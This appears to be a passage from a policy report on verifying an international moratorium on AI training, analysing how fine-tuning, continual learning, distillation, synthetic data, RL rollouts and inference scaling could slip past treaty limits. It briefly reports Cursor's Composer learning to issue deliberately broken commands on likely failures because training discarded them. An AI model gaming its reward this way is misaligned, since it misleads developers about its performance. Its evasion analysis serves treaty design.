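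Operators can also merge an adapter into the model by calculating *W* + γ*BA* once and storing the result as ordinary weights. The merged model needs its own entry on the approved list, and the verifier has to check that the weights match that entry exactly. In the reinforcement-learning runs that *What Broke & Why* (2026) examines, no weight moved by more than one percent of the original weights' standard deviation, with either LoRA or full fine-tuning. LoRA also left the first and last layers bit-for-bit unchanged. A verifier who tolerated such small differences, or sampled only those two layers in a LoRA run, would have missed the training.

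### Learning during use

In test-time training, a model's weights change while it works on an input. A simple version takes a few training steps on the prompt, answers with the changed weights, and then restores the original weights for the next user.

Some models build a similar process into ordinary inference. One of the Qwen models in the tests by O'Neill and colleagues uses a design called gated DeltaNet in three-quarters of its layers. Each of these layers keeps a matrix *S* of fixed size as its memory of the text. For every token, the layer calculates a key *k* and a value *v*, then adjusts *S* so that multiplying it by *k* gives something closer to *v*. Leaving out the gate, which makes old entries fade, the rule is:

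*S* ← *S* − β(*Sk* − *v*)*k*ᵀ

This is a step of gradient descent on the squared difference between *Sk* and *v*. If *S* = 2, *k* = 3, *v* = 9 and β = 0.02, then *S* moves to 2.18, as the weight did in the one-weight model. A treaty that banned all gradient descent could therefore outlaw normal use of an existing model.

A more practical test would be whether anything carries over to the next conversation. The memory in a DeltaNet layer starts empty in each conversation and depends only on the model and the text, so a verifier can reproduce it like a KV cache. In one part of its service for Kimi K3, LMSYS (2026) already rebuilds this kind of state by replaying inputs instead of saving a copy at every step. Test-time training that restores the original weights could pass a similar check if the rerun repeated the training steps. But its backward passes might set off a power classifier, and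 a random check of the weights might happen halfway through an update.

Continual learning keeps the changes. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, has used it for a model called Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours:

1. The company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version.
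2. Software turns the users' reactions into rewards.
3. A training run uses the rewards to adjust all of the model's weights, not just an adapter.
4. If the new version passes its tests, the company releases it to users.

In the company's own comparison, this raised the measure of Composer edits kept by users by 2.28 percent and lowered the measure of dissatisfied replies by 3.13 percent. The cycle also taught Composer to issue deliberately broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training software discarded those examples and so never penalized them. The developers fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. A regulator who approved one version of such a product would know little about the next day's version.

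### How much a small update can add

For ordinary fine-tuning on examples, adapters perform almost as well as full fine-tuning. O'Neill and colleagues at the AI company Baseten compared the two on data from four Baseten customers, using nine models with up to 32 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning did at least as well in all 72 comparisons, but adapters achieved a median of 98 percent of full fine-tuning's improvement while training 3 to 13 percent as many weights.

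Adapters save less computation than memory. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), LoRA brought a 0.6-billion-parameter model to the same level as full fine-tuning with 85 to 95 percent of the computation. Each LoRA step used less computation, but LoRA needed more steps, which offset much of the saving. Each setting was run only once, so the figures are approximate.

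The gap widens when there is more to learn. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a test of continued pre-training on a Llama 2 model, in which even a rank-256 adapter did not match full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines attributes this to limited capacity. A neural network can store about two bits per weight, while a typical text dataset contains roughly one bit per token. By that estimate, the rank-1 Llama adapter could absorb about 6 million tokens of text, whereas V3's pre-training used 14.8 trillion.

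Reinforcement learning needs far less capacity, because the model may learn only about one bit from each attempt: whether it succeeded. In one of Thinking Machines' experiments, the Llama model made 320,000 attempts at mathematics problems. Even a rank-1 adapter can hold more than 320,000 bits, and it matched full fine-tuning. *SRPO* (2026) reports that, with another reinforcement-learning method, an adapter reached 97.8 percent of full fine-tuning's accuracy on a mathematics contest while training 1.3 percent as many weights.

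The gains can be large and cheap. LMSYS trained an adapter for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest from 43.3 to 76.7 percent in 12 hours. The same chips generated the model's attempts at problems and did the training. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites a project that substantially improved the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about $9. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, $9 pays for at most 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, about one six-hundredth of the draft treaty's Monitored Threshold.

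A more important example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made from V3-Base by reinforcement learning alone, using 5.3 million attempts. If these averaged 8,000 tokens, the training passes took about 10²² operations, a tenth of the draft's Strict Post-training Threshold. Thinking Machines predicts that an adapter could have produced the same result, but has not tested this.

The hardware needed for training can also be modest. XYZ Labs' *Orbit Claims Single-Node RL Post-Training for Trillion-Parameter AI Models* relays the developer SphereLab's claim that one machine with eight B200 chips is enough for reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model. Such a machine has only slightly more computing power than the 16 H100s that the draft would leave undeclared. But the engineering is not yet routine. Patronus AI's *Getting GLM-5.2 NVFP4 Post-Training Off the Ground* describes faults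 in arithmetic and memory use that the company had to fix before it could train an adapter for a 744-billion-parameter model.

All these updates start from models that much larger training runs had already made capable, and most of the tests use mathematics, where software can check the answers. The results are fairly strong evidence that small updates can improve an existing model, but weak evidence that they could replace pre-training. Further training can also make a product competitive. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's openly released Kimi K2.5, and according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 rivaled Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at programming. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart focused on pre-training but expected that agreements might later have to cover post-training too.

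### Four possible rules

**A ban on every weight update** would be the easiest rule to check, using the loading server, rehashes and reruns described earlier. Users would lose custom models and products like Composer would stop improving, although companies could put some of their examples into prompts instead. The ban would still allow saved notes and retrieved documents, as well as trained prefixes unless the drafters explicitly banned them.

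**A cap of 10²² operations per customer** would affect hardly any ordinary user, since it would allow 62,500 jobs like the one at the start of this section. But it would also allow small reinforcement-learning runs with large effects, perhaps including one like R1-Zero's. Enforcement would rely on declared training records and capacity accounting, and the accounting is too imprecise to find a small undeclared run. A rack of 72 H100s could train an R1-sized model on 2 billion tokens in 1.7 hours, and in the earlier example such a rack could have five unexplained hours a day.

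One option is to **approve adapters by size and hash**, which the server that loads them could enforce without observing any training. Users would have to wait for approval, and a product updated every five hours would need about 1,750 approvals a year. A size limit would restrict how much new text an adapter could absorb, but would do little against reinforcement learning, for which a rank-1 adapter can be enough. Since a hash does not show what an adapter can do, the approving body would also have to test each one or examine how the developer trained it.

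**Operators could confine fine-tuning to separate machines.** They would train adapters only in a closely monitored room, then send them to the serving pods through the loading server. Lucid Computing's design already moves fine-tuning out of its pods, but it leaves detecting any fine-tuning inside a single pod to a later system of reruns.

The number of chips in the room would limit the computation done there. Three H100s could run about 1,600 jobs a day like the one at the start of this section, but would need more than a year to reach 10²³ operations. However, a model of R1's size would need at least ten H100s to hold it. Customers would also have to let their private data into a room that inspectors watch, and operators could no longer do what LMSYS did with Kimi K3 and use the same chips for training and serving. The verifier would still need memory checks or regular erasure on the serving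 pods to stop operators from training there in secret.

### Permitted updates that add up

Suppose an operator updates an R1-sized model every five hours, the interval Cursor uses for Composer, and trains on 2 billion tokens each time. One update takes 4.4 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a twentieth of the Monitored Threshold. If an agreement judged each update separately, the operator would never have to report one. The table shows how soon the updates' combined operations would pass each of the draft's limits.

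| Limit | Updates needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold (10²² FLOP) | 23 | 5 days |
| Strict Post-training Threshold (10²³ FLOP) | 226 | 47 days |
| Strict Threshold (10²⁴ FLOP) | 2,253 | 15 months |

If the operator trained adapters instead, the savings in computation would stretch the 47 days to about 70.

An agreement could close this gap by keeping a running total for each model. Each new version would be recorded with the version it came from, and would start from that version's total. A single total for each operator would be simpler, but it would count the adapters of thousands of unrelated customers together.

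The running total also has to cover versions that the operator combines. Ten teams could each train an adapter for the same model on different data, each staying below the limit, and the operator could then add all ten adapters to the original weights. The combined model's total should include the operations used to train all ten. Otherwise, an operator could split one large run into branches, much as DiLoCo does, and declare each branch as a separate small job.

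Capability does not rise in proportion to the total. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* finds that LoRA can make a model forget some of what it knew, and that the forgetting gets worse when one adapter follows another. O'Neill and colleagues found that training more than about twice on the same examples did not improve the quality of answers. But fresh examples, which a popular service receives every day, continued to reduce the model's error.

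### Proving that fine-tuning followed a plan

A running total is only as reliable as the count for each update. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, propose zero-knowledge proofs that could support it:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the starting weights, the dataset and a plan. The plan fixes the adapter's rank, the training settings and the number of batches.
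2. For each step, the developer proves that the examples came from the dataset, that the calculation followed the plan, and that the original weights stayed fixed.
3. Software combines these proofs into one for the whole run, which links the starting weights to the finished adapter.

The plan can also limit the kinds of data, for example to at most 5 percent medical examples. Under a moratorium, the verifier could calculate the number of operations from the step count, text length and model size, without seeing the data or the weights.

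Akgül and colleagues report that, for texts of 2,048 tokens, proving each step takes 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16. At rank 8, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 47 hours. Anyone could check the final proof in under 0.2 seconds.

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the VeriLoRA system mentioned earlier, reports much less favorable measurements. On an A100, a training step with a single example took about two to four minutes to prove, plus three to nine minutes to commit to the data, depending on the model. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take between one and three months. Akgül and colleagues report lower figures, but these need independent confirmation because their formula for the computation required omits multiplication by the fixed weights, which is part of every training pass. They also do not consider their method ready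 for full fine-tuning, which Composer uses.

A loading server could refuse any adapter without a valid proof. Each proof would start from the hash of the previous version, so the operator could not leave earlier updates out of the total. But an adapter trained and used inside one pod never passes through the server, so the verifier would need memory checks or reruns to find it.

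## Inference whose output is used for training

In Cursor's five-hour cycle, when a programmer asks Composer to fix a bug, the answer helps the programmer and also becomes training data for the next version of the model. The chips perform the same computation whether the text is for a customer, for training or for both, and the only difference is where the text goes afterwards. Power meters and traffic counters therefore can't separate the two uses, and a rerun of the computation would match in either case.

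Text generated by inference changes no model until somebody trains on it, which requires chips. An operator could send the text to unmonitored chips or store it until the moratorium ends. How much inference on the monitored chips would help depends on the kind of training.

### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is text that one model writes so that another can learn from it. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a report for the research institute GovAI, describes one way to make it. A developer has a capable model use a lot of computing power on each problem in mathematics or programming. Software checks the proofs and programs, and the developer adds the best ones to the data for the next pre-training run. Essays are harder to check, but a model could write many of them, revise them and grade them. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have trained its o3 model on data from many runs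 of the earlier o1.

A model can also grade human-written text so that the developer can drop the weakest documents. It could output a single bit per document, which would add very little to a count of outgoing text.

Few public figures exist for the computing involved, but R1's operation counts give a range for generation's share of it. R1 takes 74 billion operations to generate a token, and training a model of the same size on that token takes 222 billion. Generation would account for a quarter of the total operations if the developer trained once on everything it generated, and 77 percent if it trained once on only the best tenth.

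Monitored chips could generate all of the training data. If a rack of 72 GB200 chips ran R1 at 10,000 tokens per second per chip, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin treat as an upper estimate, it would write 62 billion tokens a day, or about 124 GB of text. Training an R1-sized model on all of that text would take 1.4 × 10²² operations, somewhat more than the draft treaty's Monitored Threshold. One unmonitored rack of the same kind could do this in about 13 hours at the training speed that Lucid Computing assumes.

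A hidden rack can therefore train on the output of fewer than two monitored racks, and a large operator would soon have more text than it could train on. If 0.1 percent of all chips were hidden, there would be about 1,000 monitored racks for each hidden one. Even if only ten of them wrote training data, the hidden rack could train on less than a fifth of it. The operator would gain by picking the best fifth, and the hidden rack would not have to spend time generating data. But however good the data, the hidden rack would still need 40 days to perform the 10²⁴ operations of the Strict Threshold.

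### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher), which is usually larger or slower. The student can learn from the teacher's text alone, but it learns more from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word. If the teacher gives "blue" a probability of 60 percent, "grey" 30 percent and "clear" 10 percent, the text will contain only one of the three. A student trained on all the probabilities also learns that "grey" was a reasonable choice and "purple" was not.

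Text alone can still produce a strong student. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. On five tests of mathematics, programming, science and following instructions, the student's scores were 86 to 91 percent of R1's, based on figures in *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025). The Qwen model was capable before this training, so only part of its score comes from R1's answers.

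A small student also takes less computing to train. Training an 8-billion-parameter student on the example rack's 62 billion tokens would take 3 × 10²¹ operations, or less than three hours on the hidden rack. The operator might not need to hide the run, since it would stay below the Monitored Threshold. An agreement could also count the operations used to generate the data, as Ord says the European Union's AI Act does. The total would then be 7.6 × 10²¹ operations, 61 percent of them for generation, which is still below the threshold.

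Repeating the process could take a model much further. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. A model suggested moves, and a search procedure used the model thousands of times to look ahead. Combining the two produced far better play than the model alone. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the moves the search chose, and the improved model guided the next search. Each round used 25,000 games, and Ord calculates that there were about 1,160 rounds. After 36 hours, the program had overtaken the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol.

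Ord is unsure whether this would work for language models, and he noted in October 2025 that no lab appeared to have succeeded. If it does work, restricting monitored chips to approved models would seriously hinder it. The monitored chips could generate the data for the first round, but the improved model would not be approved, so the hidden chips would have to generate the data for every later round.

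### Reinforcement-learning rollouts

Reinforcement learning also alternates between generating and training, often for hundreds of steps. In a common method called GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts, or rollouts, at each problem, and software scores them. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success counts as +1.73 and each failure as −0.58. The update then makes the successful answers more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed, or all fail, every value is zero and the group gives the model no training signal.

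Generation often takes most of the effort, because attempts can be long and many are wasted. In INTELLECT-2, a run on a 32-billion-parameter model, volunteers in many places generated the attempts and a central cluster did the training. Jaghouar and colleagues report that inference took 4.5 times as many operations as training. Most other figures are shares of time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) collects several and adds its own. *SortedRL* (2026), on a scheduling method for speeding up such training, and *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), on the training of a Cantonese language model, provide further examples.

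| Measurement | Share taken by generation |
|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | 82% of operations |
| *SortedRL*, with answers of up to 16,000 tokens | 70% of computing resources |
| Earlier studies cited by Gholipour and colleagues | About 70%, 85% and over 90% of time |
| New tests by Gholipour and colleagues | 49–58% of time |
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, first stage | 23–37% of time |
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, second stage, with longer answers | 81–87% of time |

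Generation's share of time overstates its share of the arithmetic, because decode leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. The INTELLECT-2 figure may also be too high. Generating a token takes two operations per weight and training on it takes six, so a factor of 4.5 implies more than 13 generated tokens for each one used in training. The run discarded many attempts, but perhaps not that many.

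If the factor is right, a hidden cluster that left generation to monitored chips could complete a training run 5.5 times as large as it could alone. That could matter at the frontier, since Ord cites a report that xAI used roughly as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when it made Grok 4. INTELLECT-2 raised the original model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest only from 76.6 to 78.8, so it is better evidence that the work can be divided this way than that the result is worth having.

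### Why rollouts need the changing model

Monitored chips can generate useful rollouts only if they run the model that the hidden cluster is training. INTELLECT-2's volunteers therefore kept downloading new weights. In a test on a smaller model, rollouts from weights up to four steps old worked as well for training as rollouts from current weights. The distribution servers kept only the last five versions of the weights to save disk space. Deleting older versions did little harm, because the project usually rejected rollouts from outdated weights.

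*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a later training run by the same company, Prime Intellect, on a 106-billion-parameter model with up to 512 H200s. Its inference machines ran vLLM, the ordinary serving program, with an added command for loading new weights. The machines switched to new weights in the middle of an answer, and the system discarded answers generated with too many versions of the weights.

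A loading server that admits only approved weights would block the first of these updates. Attempts from the approved model might still help the hidden model at first, but they would become less useful with every step.

Traffic limits would be a much weaker obstacle. Prime Intellect needed an average of 14 minutes to send 62 GB of weights to the volunteers, and the run continued during the transfer. More recent methods send far less. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that about 99 percent of a model's 16-bit weights stay the same from one step to the next. Reinforcement learning usually changes the weights so little at each step that most changes are lost in rounding to 16 bits until they add up in the training cluster's high-precision copy.

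Sending only the changed weights reduced an update for a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 GB to 140 MB, and the inference machines could reconstruct the new weights exactly. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also calculate a reduction of about 100 times in *SparseRL-Sync*, using a simplified cost model. None of these studies tested a model of R1's size, but the same reduction would bring its update down to about 13 GB. At 10 MB per second, that update would reach a pod in 22 minutes, about as long as one round of training took in INTELLECT-2. At Lucid Computing's limit, it would take less than two minutes.

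The attempts add very little data. Each round of INTELLECT-2 used 4,096 of them, which would total only 82 MB of text even at 10,000 tokens each. Repeated prompts could suggest that the output is being used for training, because the model attempted each problem 16 times, and Gholipour and colleagues note that the same problems often return in later rounds. But developers also repeat prompts when they test a model, so repetition could justify a closer look but would not prove that the output was used for training.

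Prime Intellect had a problem similar to the verifier's, because it could not trust the volunteers to run the right weights. Its checks worked much like the second version of DiFR. Each volunteer's machine recorded a fingerprint of the model's final internal results every 32 tokens, which slowed generation by about one percent. A trusted machine then checked a sample of the answers up to 100 times faster than the volunteers had generated them. To catch a volunteer who wrote the text with a smaller model and fingerprinted it with the right one, Prime Intellect also checked whether the right model would likely have chosen those tokens. Inspectors could use the same checks under a moratorium, but like DiFR's, they might miss a very small update to the weights.

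### Stockpiling for the end of the moratorium

Unlike rollouts, synthetic data does not go out of date, so an operator that cannot train now can store it for later. In a year, the example rack would generate 23 trillion tokens, more than DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. Storing them would take 45 TB of drive space, costing about €800 at the prices Cankaya and colleagues assume. If the state then left the agreement, 100,000 H100s could train an R1-sized model on all of these tokens in about 14 hours, under the optimistic assumptions of the first table.

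More text from the same model would eventually add little, and a stockpile of unchecked answers would mostly teach a new model to imitate the old one. The most valuable part would be answers that software had checked, along with the problems and the checking software, which an operator could also reuse in reinforcement learning. A stockpile would shorten the time between leaving an agreement and having a better model, and the parties should allow for this when estimating how much warning they would get.

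Verification methods that rerun inference require the prover to store every prompt and answer for weeks or months, and this archive would make good training data. One remedy would be to encrypt it so that it opens only with keys from both the prover and the verifier. However, the operator handles the text before encryption and could keep an unencrypted copy.

### Rules on models, outputs and customers

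A rule that monitored chips may run **only approved models** would be the most effective, because it would stop rollouts from an updated model and limit distillation to a single round. It would not stop synthetic data generation or grading. Users of standard chatbots would notice no difference, but companies with custom models would have to wait for approval of each version.

Caps on bulk output could restrict some of what remains. Suppose each customer may receive 10 million tokens a day (an invented figure), or about 1,700 conversations of 6,000 tokens. Few individuals would reach the cap. A law firm that wanted summaries of its whole archive or a software company with thousands of AI agents might, and would then have to wait or apply for an exemption. The cap would also be easy to get around over time with multiple accounts. R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would come to about 42 billion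 tokens at the length assumed earlier, and 100 accounts could collect that much in six weeks. The cap would barely affect grading, which produces very little output.

Another rule could forbid operators from releasing the model's full probabilities. Most users never see these, but researchers use them to study models, and developers use them to estimate how confident a model is in an answer. A traffic limit already restricts how many full lists of probabilities a rack can send. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, each list takes 400 KB per token of text. At Lucid Computing's limit, a rack could send full lists for only about 310 of the 720,000 tokens it generates each second. But a list of the 20 most likely tokens needs only about 80 bytes, and the rack could send one with every token and use less than half of the limit, so the rule would have to cover short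 lists too. A customer could still estimate the probabilities by asking the same question 100 times and counting the answers, though this would take 100 times as much generation.

One buyer could evade a cap by opening 100 accounts, so providers would need to verify customers' identities and record how much text each one receives. They could combine these records across companies, as Seferis and Fist propose for training jobs. Users would lose some privacy, which matters when they ask a chatbot about an illness or a legal problem. A state that controls its providers could falsify these records, as it could the records of training jobs.

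Retention rules would require operators and customers to delete outputs after a set time. Ordinary users would lose old conversations, and hospitals and banks may be legally required to keep theirs. Deletion is also nearly impossible to verify once text has left the data center, since a year's output from a rack fits on a few drives. Anyone could also collect text that users have published. Retention rules therefore seem to offer the least protection relative to the burden they would impose.

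### Better performance without training

An operator can also get better results from an approved model, without changing its weights, by letting it do more computation for each question. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of 100 and software can recognize a correct answer, at least one of 100 attempts will succeed 63 percent of the time, and at least one of 500 will succeed 99 percent of the time. The finished AlphaGo Zero program, for example, had an estimated rating of 5,185 with search, compared with 3,055 for the same model without it. Ord puts the best human players in the low 3,000s.

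Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) estimated in *Trading off compute in training and inference* how much training extra inference can replace. For most language tasks, they expected 10 to 100 times more inference to match about 10 times more training. Where software can easily check answers, 100,000 to a million times more inference could replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training, but they had seen this only in programming and formal mathematics. Their estimates predate models trained to reason at length, so the ratios may be different now.

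Ord, drawing on their work, estimates that ten times more inference brings the same gain as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. The gains often level off after inference has grown a few hundred or a few thousand times, but developers have been raising that limit. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much computing as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

In one of Ord's examples, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations performs like one trained with 10²⁷ when it uses 10,000 times more inference. The draft treaty's Strict Threshold is 10²⁴ operations, so an operator might get the performance of a model 1,000 times over the limit without breaking the rule. The operator could not offer that performance to many people, because the example rack can handle about 10 million 6,000-token conversations a day, but only about 1,000 if each takes 10,000 times as much computing. That would be too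 few for a public chatbot but might be plenty for a weapons program or an AI laboratory.

Limits on single jobs would not prevent this. A conversation that grew 10,000-fold would contain 60 million tokens, but the operator could split it into 60 sessions of a million tokens each and pass short notes between them. Each session would satisfy the limits on compartmentalized work, and every rerun would match.

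Ord suggests that regulators test what models can do with a large inference budget instead of relying only on the amount of computing used to train them. He also considers a second, lower training threshold for models adapted to use a lot of inference, but warns that this would complicate the rules. Under a moratorium, the parties could run such tests before adding a model to the approved list. They would have to retest models already on the list, because operators will keep finding better ways to use the same weights.
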